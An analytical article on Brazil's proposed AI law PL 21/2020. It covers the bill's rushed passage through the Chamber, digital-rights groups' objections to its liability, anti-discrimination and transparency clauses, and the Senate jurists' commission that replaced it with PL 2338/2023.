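# The Brazilian digital-rights campaign against the AI bill PL 21/2020

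## What was PL 21/2020, and how did it pass the Chamber?

PL 21/2020 was a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would have given Brazil its first general law on artificial intelligence. Eduardo Bismarck, a federal deputy from the north-eastern state of Ceará, filed it on 4 February 2020. The Chamber of Deputies passed a rewritten version on 29 September 2021, by 413 votes to 15. That version set out principles for the people who build and run AI systems and guidelines for the public bodies that might later regulate them, and it carried no penalties of its own. Brazilian digital-rights groups campaigned against the bill, and the Senate eventually shelved it in favour of a different one.

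Bismarck belonged to the PDT, a centre-left party. Silva, Pita and Costa (2022), in *Perspectivas e tendências regulatórias da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, counted 28 bills in Congress that touched on AI by the end of 2021. PDT members had written four of them, more than members of any other party, and Bismarck's was the only one that had passed one house and moved to the other.

The critics included Coalizão Direitos na Rede (the Coalition), whose name means roughly "Rights on the Net". In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), the Coalition describes itself as a collective of more than 50 civil-society organisations and dates its work on AI regulation to 2020. Data Privacy Brasil is smaller and more specialised. It combines a data protection school, which had trained more than 4,000 professionals by 2021, with a non-profit research association that has funding from the Ford Foundation,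 the Open Society Foundations and Access Now. Its technical note on the bill (Data Privacy Brasil, 2021) ends with a table of proposed wording, so the organisation still hoped to fix the text.

### How a bill moves between the houses

Brazil's Congress has two houses, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate, and a bill must pass both before it reaches the president for signature or veto. A deputy's bill starts in the Chamber and then goes to the Senate. If the Senate amends it, the bill returns to the Chamber, which chooses between the two versions, so the house that acts first has the final say on the text. Its bill may also absorb others, because Congress can attach bills on the same subject to whichever has advanced furthest. Silva and colleagues describe the two houses racing to act first, as they had already done on data protection.

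A bill in the Chamber normally goes through committees, where a legislator serving as rapporteur studies it and writes an opinion. The rapporteur may also rewrite the entire bill as a substitute text (*substitutivo*), which the house votes on in place of the original. The bill can therefore keep its original author's name even though someone else wrote the text. If deputies approve a request for urgency, the bill can go to the floor before the committees have finished with it, and the rapporteur delivers the committee's opinion there.

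### What Brazil already had

Brazil already had a general data protection law, the LGPD (Law 13.709 of 2018), which governed what companies and public bodies may do with personal data. Its stated foundations include privacy, human rights and "informational self-determination", meaning a person's control over what others do with information about them. The law gives people the right to see and correct their data. Under Article 20, they may also ask for the review of a decision made solely by a machine, such as a credit score, and ask what criteria were used, within the limits of trade secrecy.

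That covers many AI systems, but far from all. The software industry association ABES and 14 other business bodies pointed out in the *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021) that AI for oil prospecting or farming may involve no personal data.

In April 2021 the science ministry issued the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), a policy document without the force of law. One of its themes was "legislation, regulation and ethical use", under which the government hoped to balance rights against economic and technological development. Data Privacy Brasil took PL 21/2020 as an attempt to supply the legislative part, although Bismarck had filed the bill fourteen months before the strategy was issued. Silva and colleagues thought the strategy was thin and had no effective means of being carried out.

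### Bismarck's original

The February 2020 bill's official subject was "principles, rights and duties" for the use of AI in Brazil. It defined "AI agents" as those who develop or operate a system, and "stakeholders" as a separate category. It also defined an "AI impact report" as a set of documents covering the system's life cycle, with the safeguards and risk-reduction measures for each phase, including security and privacy measures. Federal, state and municipal authorities could request this report, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian “Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2021).

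Article 4 listed five foundations for the use of AI: innovation; free enterprise and competition; human rights and democratic values; equality, non-discrimination, plurality and labour rights; and privacy and data protection. Article 5 set objectives, including research into AI that was "ethical and free of prejudice", higher productivity, better public services, smaller social and regional inequalities, preparation of the labour market and international cooperation. Article 3 required anyone interpreting the law to consider AI's importance for innovation, competitiveness, growth and human development. The bill set no penalties for violating these provisions, and the research foundation Fundação Getulio Vargas devoted a chapter of its technical note on the original bill to that absence (FGV, 2022).

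### Canziani's ten articles

Luísa Canziani, a PTB deputy from Paraná, was the rapporteur in the science and technology committee. Her substitute bill kept the subject and the preference for principles but changed much of the rest, and it dropped "rights and duties" from the title. The text sent to the Senate, the Chamber of Deputies' *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020), instead establishes "foundations, principles, and guidelines".

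Article 1 states that purpose. Article 2 defines an AI system as one that pursues goals set by humans and can learn from data to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, producing predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The definition includes machine learning, logic-based and statistical methods. The bill does not cover automation that only follows parameters a programmer set in advance. This version omits Bismarck's definitions of agents, stakeholders and impact report.

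The aims in Article 3 are nearly all economic or scientific: inclusive development and well-being, competitiveness, a place in global value chains, better public services, and research that stimulates innovation in industry. Protection of the environment is new. The phrase about research free of prejudice and the aim of reducing inequalities are missing.

Article 4 expands the five foundations to fifteen. It drops labour rights and adds free expression, national defence, freedom of business models and the encouragement of self-regulation through codes of conduct, which may serve as signs of a company's compliance. The last foundation is alignment with existing statutes, including the LGPD, the consumer code and the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on online rights and duties.

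The eight principles of article 5 vary considerably in how demanding they are. AI should seek results beneficial to humanity and respect human dignity. On discrimination, the text refers to mitigating the possibility of discriminatory use and to "recommendations" that agents find and reduce unlawful bias. The transparency provisions are more concrete. People have a right to know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and who operates it. Where there may be a relevant risk to fundamental rights, they also have a right to know the general criteria on which the system works. These rights are limited by trade secrets and contrary provisions in other laws. Two further principles call for economically feasible security measures and for agents to document how they manage their systems.

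The eighth principle is a copyright exception that allows training an AI system on protected works, provided this does not harm the owner's normal exploitation of the work. Silva and colleagues report that Canziani added the exception, and one of them, Marina Pita, discloses having worked to get it included.

Article 6 is the longest and concerns what the state may do later. It sets these conditions on future regulation:

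- Specific rules for AI may come only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law.
- The competent body for each sector acts, within that sector's own framework.
- Intervention must be proportional to the risk, which the regulator weighs against the system's benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI.
- Public consultation and an analysis of regulatory impact come first.

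The government is to encourage innovation in low-risk systems with flexible techniques. For high-risk systems, it may request information on security and prevention measures, again subject to trade secrecy. This power is the closest remaining equivalent to the old impact report.

Under the same article, future liability rules are to be based on fault unless another law provides otherwise, so an injured person must prove that someone acted negligently or intentionally. Brazilian lawyers call this "subjective" liability. Strict, or "objective", liability still applies to consumer claims. Consumers must prove the harm and its cause but not fault, and each agent is liable to them only to the extent of its actual part in the harm. Public bodies and private providers of public services are liable for damage their agents cause, and may recover the money from an agent who was at fault.

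Article 7 lists things for governments at every level to promote, including investment in research, training for a changing job market, new teaching methods and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). Under Article 8, sectoral bodies would follow regulations from the federal executive to monitor how operators manage concrete risks, establish "rights, duties, and responsibilities", and recognise self-regulatory institutions. Agencies would thus decide later much of what a reader might expect to find in the law itself.

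Article 9 reserves legislation and regulation on AI to the federal level. Ceará had passed a law in 2021 requiring human supervision of AI systems, and the Federal District had one on facial recognition. According to ABES, the industry's representative at a July hearing, Loren Spíndola, cited such local initiatives as a reason for wanting a national framework. Under article 10, the law would have taken effect 90 days after publication.

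### From urgency to the floor

The decisive step came on 6 July 2021, seventeen months after Bismarck filed the bill, when the Chamber approved urgency for it. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of digital regulation, gives that as the date the Chamber passed the bill itself. This must be a mistake, because two days later the committee was still holding a hearing and Canziani was still promising to write her text.

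At that hearing, on 8 July, speakers with differing views urged caution. Rafael Sebben of Fenainfo, a federation of IT companies, opposed any regulation. Fábio Cozman, who directed an AI centre at the University of São Paulo, noted that the European Union expected to spend two or three years discussing its own proposal. Gustavo Rodrigues of the research institute IRIS wanted a broad process involving many sectors, like those Brazil had used for the Marco Civil and the LGPD. Canziani replied that urgency was partly meant to give the subject prominence, and promised "a lot of dialogue" before the vote.

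Another hearing followed on 30 August. One speaker's slides, *Princípios, direitos e deveres para o uso de IA (PL 21/2020)* (Vainzof, 2021), include the case of a Dutch government algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, which a ruling had found unlawful because its rules were neither clear nor verifiable enough. Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, also spoke at one of the committee's hearings, and his organisation's technical note came afterwards.

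The Chamber debated the bill on 29 September in a virtual sitting. According to the official summary, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021), the deputies first considered a motion to take the bill off the agenda. Canziani then gave her opinion. The Workers' Party (PT) sought to postpone the discussion by one session, and its deputy Leo de Brito argued that the text needed adjustments. After a short debate, the PT withdrew its obstruction and supported the bill, and Bismarck thanked de Brito from the floor for this.

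The Chamber passed the bill 413 to 15, according to TozziniFreire. The left-wing PSOL was the only party to oppose it. The Rio Times reported that PSOL's leader, Talíria Petrone, acknowledged that the text had improved but wanted more hearings and a longer debate, as with the Marco Civil.

The Chamber then rejected two PT amendments. One would have required a publicly available impact study before anyone developed a high-risk AI project. Accounts of the other differ. Congresso em Foco, a news site covering Congress, says it concerned mechanisms for users to help prevent discrimination, while TozziniFreire says it concerned diversity measures in public administration.

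### Was it rushed?

In the title of a statement published on 23 September, six days before the vote, the Coalition said that AI cannot be regulated *a toque de caixa* (in a hurry). The obvious reply is that nearly twenty months passed between the bill's introduction on 4 February 2020 and the vote on 29 September 2021. The business groups argued along these lines in their manifesto, saying that some signatories had followed the subject for years, that there had been public hearings, and that the country was ready for a law of principles. Canziani told the floor that failing to approve the bill that day would inhibit investment.

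But the twenty months apply to Bismarck's text, which the Chamber did not pass. ABES dates Canziani's substitute to 28 September, the day before the vote. Even that was probably not the final wording, because the deputies voted on a *subemenda substitutiva global*, a further complete text of the kind a rapporteur offers in response to amendments. The version that passed was therefore a day old at most. Earlier drafts may well have circulated, and the Coalition, writing five days before the substitute's date, clearly knew that something was coming. Still, Data Privacy Brasil's note from that September examines articles 3, 4 and 5 in Bismarck's wording, which the Chamber was about to discard.

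The bill skipped the committee vote. Silva and colleagues write that it effectively went through the committees, which is true of the hearings. But Canziani gave the science and technology committee's opinion on the floor, so no committee had debated, amended and voted on the substitute first. There was no public consultation on the substitute either, though article 6 would have required one before any later rule on AI. Silva and colleagues go too far when they call the bill a product of closed offices, given who spoke in July and August, but the complaint that the text itself was rushed seems to me correct.

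 The dates bear it out: the topic had been before the Chamber for a long time, and the wording had not.

Unnamed advisers to the Digital Front, a cross-party caucus on the digital economy, told Silva and colleagues that the Chamber sped up PL 21/2020 to get ahead of PL 872/2021, a more restrictive bill by senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. The timing is consistent with this explanation. The Senate had put PL 872/2021 on its floor agenda without committee stages because its committees were not working during the pandemic, and a speaker in the Senate debate on that bill remarked that PL 21/2020 was moving under urgency rules in the Chamber.

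Canziani was close to the caucus and became its president in October 2021, at a ceremony that the head of Google in Brazil opened. Silva and colleagues say she was appointed rapporteur because she was the caucus's president, but this cannot be right, as she was already rapporteur in July.

Silva and colleagues reasoned that if the aim was to secure the last word for the Chamber, nobody needed the Senate to act quickly. The Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, sent the bill to the Senate on 30 September 2021, the day after the vote. The Senate formally read it four months later, on 3 February 2022, according to the Senado Federal's official record of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*.

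## What did the digital-rights groups object to, and were they right?

The critics complained that PL 21/2020 created no enforceable duties and weakened rights Brazilians already had. The bill's text largely supports the first complaint. It weakened existing rights in fewer places than the critics claimed, but they do not seem to have noticed the clearest loss, which was in consumer law.

In 2021 the Coalition's main public objection was that the bill was moving too fast. Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta recall in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* that digital-rights organisations first attacked the speed of the vote, while a group of civil-law jurists published an open letter against the liability rule. Zanatta directs Data Privacy Brasil's research association, so this is a participant's account. The Coalition's clause-by-clause criticism comes from a submission of 30 June 2022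 to the jurists' commission, the panel of legal experts that the Senate had by then appointed to redraft the bill. The evidence for its views on particular clauses in 2021 therefore comes from later accounts.

The critics were also discussing different versions of the bill. Data Privacy Brasil's technical note deals with Bismarck's sixteen-article version. The Coalition's submission deals mainly with Canziani's ten-article version, as does *Promoting irresponsible AI*, a February 2022 commentary on the website of the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Its authors wrote in a personal capacity.

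### The case against a law of principles

Data Privacy Brasil did not object to principles as such. Precise rules are hard to write for some machine-learning systems, because people can see the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other. Until institutions are ready for specific duties, principles at least give developers a goal and civil society something to invoke. The organisation also conceded that strict lists of permitted and forbidden practices had worked badly in the past.

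The organisation objected to a law that contained little besides principles. In the legal theory the note relies on, a principle is a command to achieve something as far as circumstances allow. Without oversight or enforcement, a company can always claim that it did what circumstances allowed. The organisation thought voluntary ethics codes had already failed in this way, partly because they treated harm as a matter of individual choice in a free market and missed harm to whole groups.

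The note first asked for two more principles, precaution and prevention. Precaution comes from environmental law, where the Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. For AI, precaution would require an analysis before anyone uses a system. The more definite the threat to fundamental rights, the more safeguards the operator would need, and in the worst cases the operator could not use the system at all. Prevention would apply once the operator had decided to use the system, and would require continued testing, audits and a search for faults. The note admits that precaution has more than eleven meanings in the literature.

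The more practical request concerned impact assessments. Bismarck's bill already provided for an impact report but left its contents vague. Data Privacy Brasil wanted a public document setting out the system's aims and techniques, the categories and source of its data, the method of risk analysis, how affected people had taken part, any internal audits, and the safeguards. Operators of high-risk systems would have to produce one before deployment, and public bodies in every case. The organisation had learned from the LGPD that requiring a report without setting a minimum procedure leaves everyone unsure what to do.

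It also called for a chapter on government use, because citizens have little bargaining power against the state that runs their schools, hospitals and police. Public bodies would consult affected people before adopting a system, and suppliers could not use trade secrecy to block an audit. A council with members from government, business, universities and civil society would support enforcement.

These proposals also had gaps. The annex of suggested wording contains no fines and does not define "high risk", although the note cites the European Union's classification as a possible method. Most of the additions to the opening articles are more principles. The impact report is the main requirement in the annex that a court or regulator could readily have enforced.

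The note did not discuss articles 7 and 8 of the original bill, which gave people affected by an AI system the right to know who was responsible for it and what criteria it used, and let them go to court individually or collectively. Article 9 required AI developers and operators, among other things, to assess a system's risks before deploying it and to shut it down if human control was no longer possible. Canziani's substitute contains none of these articles. The bill that passed was therefore further from what Data Privacy Brasil wanted than the one it had criticised.

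In *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, Salomão, Leme and colleagues (2022) at Fundação Getulio Vargas considered the original bill binding, above all because of the duties in article 9, and disagreed with the view that it was barely a law. But they found that it did not clearly assign responsibility and had no penalties, unlike the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which had fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. They recommended penalties, a liability model that varied with risk, and further public consultation. By their reasoning, the substitute was even weaker, because it no longer contained article 9.

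The bill's supporters answered these objections. TozziniFreire Advogados (2022) argued to the jurists' commission that both the definitions and the duties should stay general, because legislators write slowly and a detailed law may describe a technology that no longer exists. In her report on the substitute, Canziani warned of "regulatory excesses" that would discourage people from adopting AI, so she proposed no bans and no advance list of high-risk systems. ABES and its allies held that the Constitution and existing statutes already applied to AI, so Brazil needed neither a new authority nor new sanctions, especially with public money short.

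The obsolescence argument is good against rules tied to a particular technique, but weaker against a duty to assess a system or document its faults, which can stay the same while the technique changes. The Marco Civil, which supporters of light regulation liked to cite as a model, combined principles with specific rules on net neutrality and the retention of connection records. On innovation, neither the business manifesto nor the law firm's letter names a project that such duties had stopped. The FGV researchers also thought that vague principles could create the legal uncertainty that supporters hoped to avoid.

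ABES was right that existing penalties would have remained. A company that broke the LGPD while using AI could still have been fined under the LGPD. But a company that broke only the new law, say by failing to tell customers they were talking to a chatbot, would have faced no penalty. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) pointed out that a regulator would have nothing to do if there were no obligations to oversee. The Coalition was unsure whether Brazil should keep creating a new authority for each technology.

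Sector regulators might have filled some of these gaps, and Data Privacy Brasil also wanted to use their experience. But the "absolutely necessary" test in article 6 tied new rules to compliance with existing law, so an agency that found a harm no statute covered would have had doubtful authority to act, despite its powers under article 8. TozziniFreire listed the telecoms, insurance, securities, banking and competition regulators as examples of suitable agencies. No comparable agency exists for policing, where the critics saw some of the worst dangers.

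### Fault and consumer claims

Article 6(VI), which favoured fault-based liability "save where the law provides otherwise", drew the sharpest criticism. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary treats this as creating a fault-based regime. Strictly, it is an instruction to whoever writes later rules, but a judge with no other rule to apply might well have used fault-based liability as the default.

The critics reasoned that a system that learns from data may cause harm without any identifiable human mistake. Even where someone did make a mistake, the injured person has to find out whether it was the developer, the data supplier or the operator, usually without access to the system. As an example, the Coalition said that a company whose pricing software had colluded with a rival's could plead that no director knew. That example is weak, because Brazil's 2011 competition law already applies to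 companies regardless of fault, and the bill left it in force.

TozziniFreire defended the fault-based liability clause as suited to a bill meant to encourage AI, and expected it to operate alongside the LGPD, the Marco Civil and the consumer code. Another argument for fault-based liability is that it rewards care. A developer who meets accepted standards can avoid liability, whereas under strict liability a careful developer pays as much as a careless one when harm occurs.

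The clause's effect would have depended largely on article 927 of the Civil Code, which imposes liability without fault on anyone whose normal activity inherently creates risk for other people's rights. A judge could have treated article 927 as a law that "provides otherwise", which would have let victims of dangerous AI keep their existing claim. Another judge could have read the clause, which was newer and written specifically for AI, as Congress's decision that AI does not count as such an activity. The bill does not settle the question, so the critics had good reason to fear years of litigation.

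Consumer cases looked safer because strict liability still applied to them. The Coalition accepted that consumer law would still govern them, and ABES gave the same assurance. Neither mentioned the effect of the cap in article 6, paragraph 3, which makes a party liable only "within the limit of its effective participation". By contrast, article 7 of the consumer code, *Lei 8078/90* (1990), makes everyone who contributed to a harm jointly liable for all of it.

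Suppose a shop's face-recognition camera mistakes a customer for a known thief, guards detain her, and a court values the harm at R$30,000. With joint liability, she can collect the whole sum from the shop, which can then try to recover a share from the software company. Under paragraph 3, if the court put the shop's part at 40%, the shop would owe her only R$12,000. She would have to pursue the software company for the other R$18,000, and would lose it if the company was insolvent or out of reach abroad.

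The bill probably did weaken joint liability. A consumer's lawyer would point out that paragraph 3 also requires compliance with the consumer code. But if joint liability survived intact, the words about participation would have no effect, and courts are reluctant to read a statute that way.

### A wrongful arrest

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung commentary gives a different example, in which police arrest someone whom face-recognition software has wrongly matched to a wanted suspect. It says this had already happened in Rio de Janeiro and elsewhere, and that article 6(VI) would place an enormous burden on anyone who sought compensation.

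Under a fault-based rule, the arrested person would have to prove the harm, that the match led to the arrest, and that someone had been negligent. For example, an officer might have ignored a low confidence score or failed to check an identity card, or the operator might have loaded a poor photograph into the watch list. The police and their supplier would hold most of the evidence. If everyone had followed the manual and the software had made an error, the claim would fail.

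Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove negligence, and it would not matter why the software had failed. The defendant could still dispute what caused the harm, or argue that the arrest was lawful on the information the officers had.

But the usual defendant is the state government that runs the police, and the bill did not apply the fault rule to the state. The separate rule for public bodies, in paragraph 4 of article 6, refers to fault only when the state seeks to recover from its agent the damages it has paid. This rule repeats article 37 of the Constitution almost word for word, and an ordinary statute could not have overridden that article. A private metro operator with its own cameras would also come under paragraph 4. The commentary omits paragraph 4, which makes the example misleading.

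The commentary's worry about the fault rule is sound for a narrower case, in which the arrested person sues the software company instead, perhaps because Brazilian governments can take years to pay what courts order. That person bought nothing from the company, but the consumer code also protects bystanders injured by a defective product. A lawyer would probably try that argument, though a police contract for surveillance software is very different from an ordinary consumer sale. If the argument failed, the claimant would have to prove the company's negligence or persuade the court to apply article 927.

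The paper also reports that, among people whom police detained with the help of face recognition in 2019 and whose skin colour was recorded, 90% had darker skin. That figure covers all such detentions, mistaken or not, so it does not measure how often the software was wrong. Figueira and colleagues put the black share of Brazil's population at 56.3%, far below 90%, but they also report that 78% of the people killed by police in 2020 were black. Policing was heavily skewed even without the software, and the detention figure cannot show how much the software added. Figueira and colleagues also report that 80% of those wrongly imprisoned through facial recognition in Rio were black, but this may include cases in which witnesses picked a face from police photographs.

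In any case compensation comes only after the arrest. The Coalition's answer to face recognition in public spaces was to ban it.

### Discrimination and bias

Bismarck's original text included a principle of non-discrimination that required the "impossibility" of using AI for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive purposes. The LGPD has almost the same wording for the use of personal data. Canziani changed the principle to *mitigação da possibilidade*, the mitigation of the possibility of such use, in the final Portuguese text (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023). This turned a ban into a duty to make such use less likely. No practical difficulty explains the change, because the original wording concerned the purposes for which people use a system and did not require the system to be free of error.

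The commentary also claims that the new wording would reduce the scope of the LGPD, but this goes too far. The bill repealed nothing, and article 4 called for harmony with the LGPD and the consumer code. Under a 1942 decree-law on how Brazil's laws apply, a new law does not alter an older one just by adding provisions alongside it. The older law gives way if the new one expressly repeals it, contradicts it or covers its whole subject. A lender that used personal data to exclude black applicants would still have broken the LGPD. The Coalition welcomed the harmonisation clause and asked the commission to keep it.

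The LGPD, however, does not apply to data processing carried out solely for public security. For police face recognition, the bill's weaker wording would have been the main statutory text on discrimination by AI, backed by the Constitution and the laws against racism. In this field, which worried the critics most, the bill would have removed little protection, because the LGPD hardly covered it, and would have added almost none.

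The "pursuit of neutrality" in article 5(IV) is even weaker. Under a literal reading, Congress would have been recommending that companies try to reduce biases that other laws already prohibited.

TozziniFreire Advogados defended this restraint by arguing that no AI is perfect, so a legal duty to build a system that is never biased would be impossible to meet and would discourage development. That is true, but the critics had not asked for such a duty. Data Privacy Brasil wanted government systems to be tested, audited and supplied with representative data, and developers can do and document all of this without promising a perfect result. The Coalition accepted that an abstract rule does little to help a programmer at work, and asked for impact reports and an explicit antiracist standard that any AI would have to meet to be lawful.

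### Transparency

The commentary wrongly states that the bill required transparency only when there was a high risk to fundamental rights. Of the three rights in article 5(V), only the right to learn a system's general criteria depended on risk, and the threshold was a "relevant" risk, presumably lower than a high one. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022), a submission by Coalition member IRIS, describes the three cases accurately and still objects that they restrict access to information.

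The comparison with the LGPD is less favourable to the bill. Article 20 of that law gives people the right to ask for the criteria behind an automated decision, whatever the level of risk. Bismarck's original expressly preserved this right, but Canziani's text omitted the guarantee and left only the general call for harmony with the LGPD.

A loan applicant rejected by an algorithm would most likely have kept their right under the LGPD, since the two laws can operate together. But the bill would have let the bank argue that Congress had since decided people should receive only "general criteria", and only where the risk was relevant. Keeping one sentence from the original would have prevented that argument, so the critics were right to object, even if the courts would probably have sided with the applicant.

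The bill also added a rule on chatbots that applied whether or not the system used personal data. TozziniFreire thought the transparency provisions were too strict and asked the commission to delete both the duty to identify the operator and the duty to disclose general criteria. The FGV researchers noted that some models are hard to explain fully, and that some methods of explaining them rely on equations a lay person cannot follow. They wanted legislators to decide whether explanations were meant for the public or for experts.

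In addition to disclosure, the Coalition asked for a right to an explanation and a right to have a person review an automated decision. Brazilians did not yet have a right to human review, because the LGPD gives them a review but does not require a person to conduct it. Congress had let stand a presidential veto of that requirement.

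## How did the Senate's jurists replace the bill?

By February 2022 the Senate had several bills on artificial intelligence before it, and three of them were broadly similar. PL 5051/2019, by senator Styvenson Valentim, PL 872/2021, by senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, and the Chamber's PL 21/2020 were all mainly statements of principle. Two weeks after the Senate formally read the Chamber's bill, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco appointed a commission of jurists to draft one substitute text for all three. In *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, García and Venturini (2024) attribute the commission's creation to the overlap among the bills.

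The bill's critics also saw the commission as a way to slow the bill down. IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a blog post by the researcher Paulo Rená, credits the Senate with stopping the Chamber's "exaggerated haste". The commission's members were more diplomatic at their last meeting, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). Fabrício da Mota Alves called the Chamber's proposal already quite interesting, and Bruno Bioni thanked the senators for setting a pace that suited such a complex subject. The two explanations are compatible, since merging three short bills would hardly have taken until December if the Senate had wanted only another short bill.

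### The members

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law, chaired the commission of jurists. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, and it had sixteen other members.

At least two of the jurists came from organisations in the Coalition. Bioni had founded Data Privacy Brasil, and Mariana Valente had been a director of InternetLab, a research centre on law and technology. When the commission split into five drafting groups in May, Bioni and Valente each coordinated one. Other members included the consumer-law scholar Claudia Lima Marques, the commercial lawyer Thiago Sombra and Danilo Doneda, a scholar who had helped draft the LGPD and who died days before the commission finished.

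Coalizão Direitos na Rede still objected to the commission's membership. On 23 February, six days after Pacheco's act, the Coalition published an open letter titled *Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. It welcomed the commission but pointed out that its members included no Black or Indigenous jurists and that its makeup took no account of Brazil's regions or the people AI systems affect. It added that opaque algorithms and discrimination were not purely legal subjects, and that the work needed computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. The Coalition asked Pacheco to appoint more members and asked the commission to hold public hearings with racial and gender parity.

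Pacheco did not enlarge the commission, but it held hearings. According to IRIS, the Senate's rules limited membership to people with legal training, which ruled out the computer scientists but not Black or Indigenous lawyers. Rená, who spoke at one of the hearings, estimated that a quarter of the speakers were Black, and called this share low but a substantial advance. The Senate published no data on race or gender, so García and Venturini could not check the final report's statement that the speakers were diverse in both respects. Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) concludes that the hearings partly solved the problem. They let other people speak to the commission, but its eighteen members still decided what went into the draft.

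Regional balance at the hearings was poor. García and Venturini counted 50 places for Brazilian institutions, of which São Paulo had 20, and Brasília and Rio de Janeiro had 10 each. Manaus was the only city represented from the Amazon region, with one place.

### Hearings and submissions

The commission held four days of hearings in April and May 2022, with twelve panels and 61 speakers. An international seminar followed in June, with 26 speakers. The commission also received 102 written submissions, according to Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the chair's closing address.

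The commission chose the speakers for its hearings, and academics were the largest group. Anyone could send a written submission, and businesses and their associations sent the most. García and Venturini, whose count differs slightly from the Senate's, attribute 37 submissions to the private sector, including 32 from trade associations, and 19 to civil society. No trade union sent one, although the bills touched on hiring and the job market. Venturini herself had spoken at a hearing on behalf of the Latin American group Derechos Digitales.

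The Senate's legislative staff sorted the submissions by subject and type of sender. Their summary, Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), shows that the submissions disagreed on whether a law of principles was enough. Most private-sector submissions praised that approach, including those from ABES, the banking federation Febraban, the insurers' confederation and the online advertising association IAB Brasil. Civil-society groups and several universities criticised it, and individual contributors were divided.

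Companies also wanted a narrow scope. ABES approved of the Chamber's text excluding simple automation, since a looser definition might have covered spreadsheet formulas. Abranet, an internet industry association, warned of duplicate and contradictory obligations. But businesses disagreed about the definition. Febraban thought even the Chamber's was too broad, while two São Paulo business federations preferred a generic one.

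Some opponents of detailed rules accepted some compulsion. In *Constribuição* (Pinheiro 2022), the lawyer Patricia Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues proposed general principles for everyone and separate rules for each industry. Industries would largely regulate themselves under ethics committees attached to their existing regulators. They found the European Union's risk categories rather conservative, but they also wanted some provisions against abuse by government and industry to take effect immediately.

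### What the campaigners asked for

Coalizão Direitos na Rede, which counted 51 member organisations, wanted the commission to rethink the Chamber's text from the definition onwards. Its most far-reaching request was a list of prohibited uses:

- facial recognition in public spaces
- predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast crime or pick out suspects
- autonomous weapons
- emotion recognition
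- social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness from their conduct or personality.

The regulator could add to the list. The Coalition argued that police data already reflected racism, so a system trained on it would send police back to the same communities and produce more of the same data. On emotion recognition, it argued that there is no scientific basis for reading emotions from facial expressions alone.

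The Coalition wanted human rights impact assessments for systems that remained legal. Developers or users would carry them out at the start of design, on completion, after any substantial change, before purchase or use, and periodically after that. Affected groups would take part from the beginning, and the results would be public except for trade secrets.

The Coalition sided with the technology industry on copyright. It asked the jurists to keep the exception for training AI on protected works and to extend it explicitly to images and other works. It cited a Brazilian immunologist who had used photographs of a parasite to train a system that could detect disease with an ordinary microscope. Having to find and pay every owner of such photographs could make this kind of research impossible.

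The Chamber's bill defined only one term, while the European proposal defined 44, so IRIS asked for separate definitions of those who build, supply and use an AI system. The institute wanted the law to reach foreign companies whose systems affected people in Brazil. It also proposed strict liability for companies, which would compensate victims first and then divide the cost among themselves. Individual employees, researchers and programmers would be liable only if they were at fault.

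IRIS also identified a weakness in the LGPD's right to a review, which covers only decisions made solely by a machine. Public bodies commonly use software to support an official who formally makes the decision. A benefits office could therefore follow a program's recommendation every time and still say that claimants had no right to a review. IRIS asked for a right without that condition, and for a human reviewer.

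### The bill that Pacheco filed

The jurists unanimously approved their draft in December 2022. It had just over 40 articles, and the accompanying report had more than 900 pages. The Senate attached the report to PL 21/2020, according to MundoCoop, a news site for cooperatives. Pacheco filed the draft as his own bill, PL 2338/2023, in early May 2023.

This last step moved the final say from the Chamber to the Senate, where the new bill began. If the draft had gone forward as a substitute for PL 21/2020, the Chamber could have restored its own 2021 text, as Rená had warned.

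The chair's address describes three pillars: rights for affected people, categories of risk, and governance. The twelve principles include prevention and precaution, the two that Data Privacy Brasil had asked for in 2021. MercoPress' *Bill to regulate AI submitted at Brazil's Senate* (2023) notes that the bill also mentioned labour rights, which Canziani's version had dropped.

The jurists' draft would give people the right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and to have its decision explained, usually within 15 days. They could contest decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected their interests, and ask for a person to review them. An operator could avoid human review only by proving that it was impossible, and would then have to offer an effective alternative. The right to human review would also cover partly automated decisions, which closed the gap that IRIS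 had described.

The jurists' bill would require every supplier to assess its system's risk before putting it on the market. It listed high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, education, health, justice, biometric identification and criminal investigation. It banned systems that manipulate people subliminally into harmful behaviour, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people, and general social scoring by public authorities. The supervisory authority could add uses to either list.

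The jurists' draft restricted police use of facial recognition in public spaces but did not ban it. Continuous remote identification would require a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation in each case. It could be used only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence of over two years, to find victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress. A person would have to check the match before anyone acted on it. Since Brazil had no such federal law, the draft, read literally, would have stopped this use until Congress passed one. Ação Educativa nevertheless records that civil society criticised the jurists for not adopting a ban.

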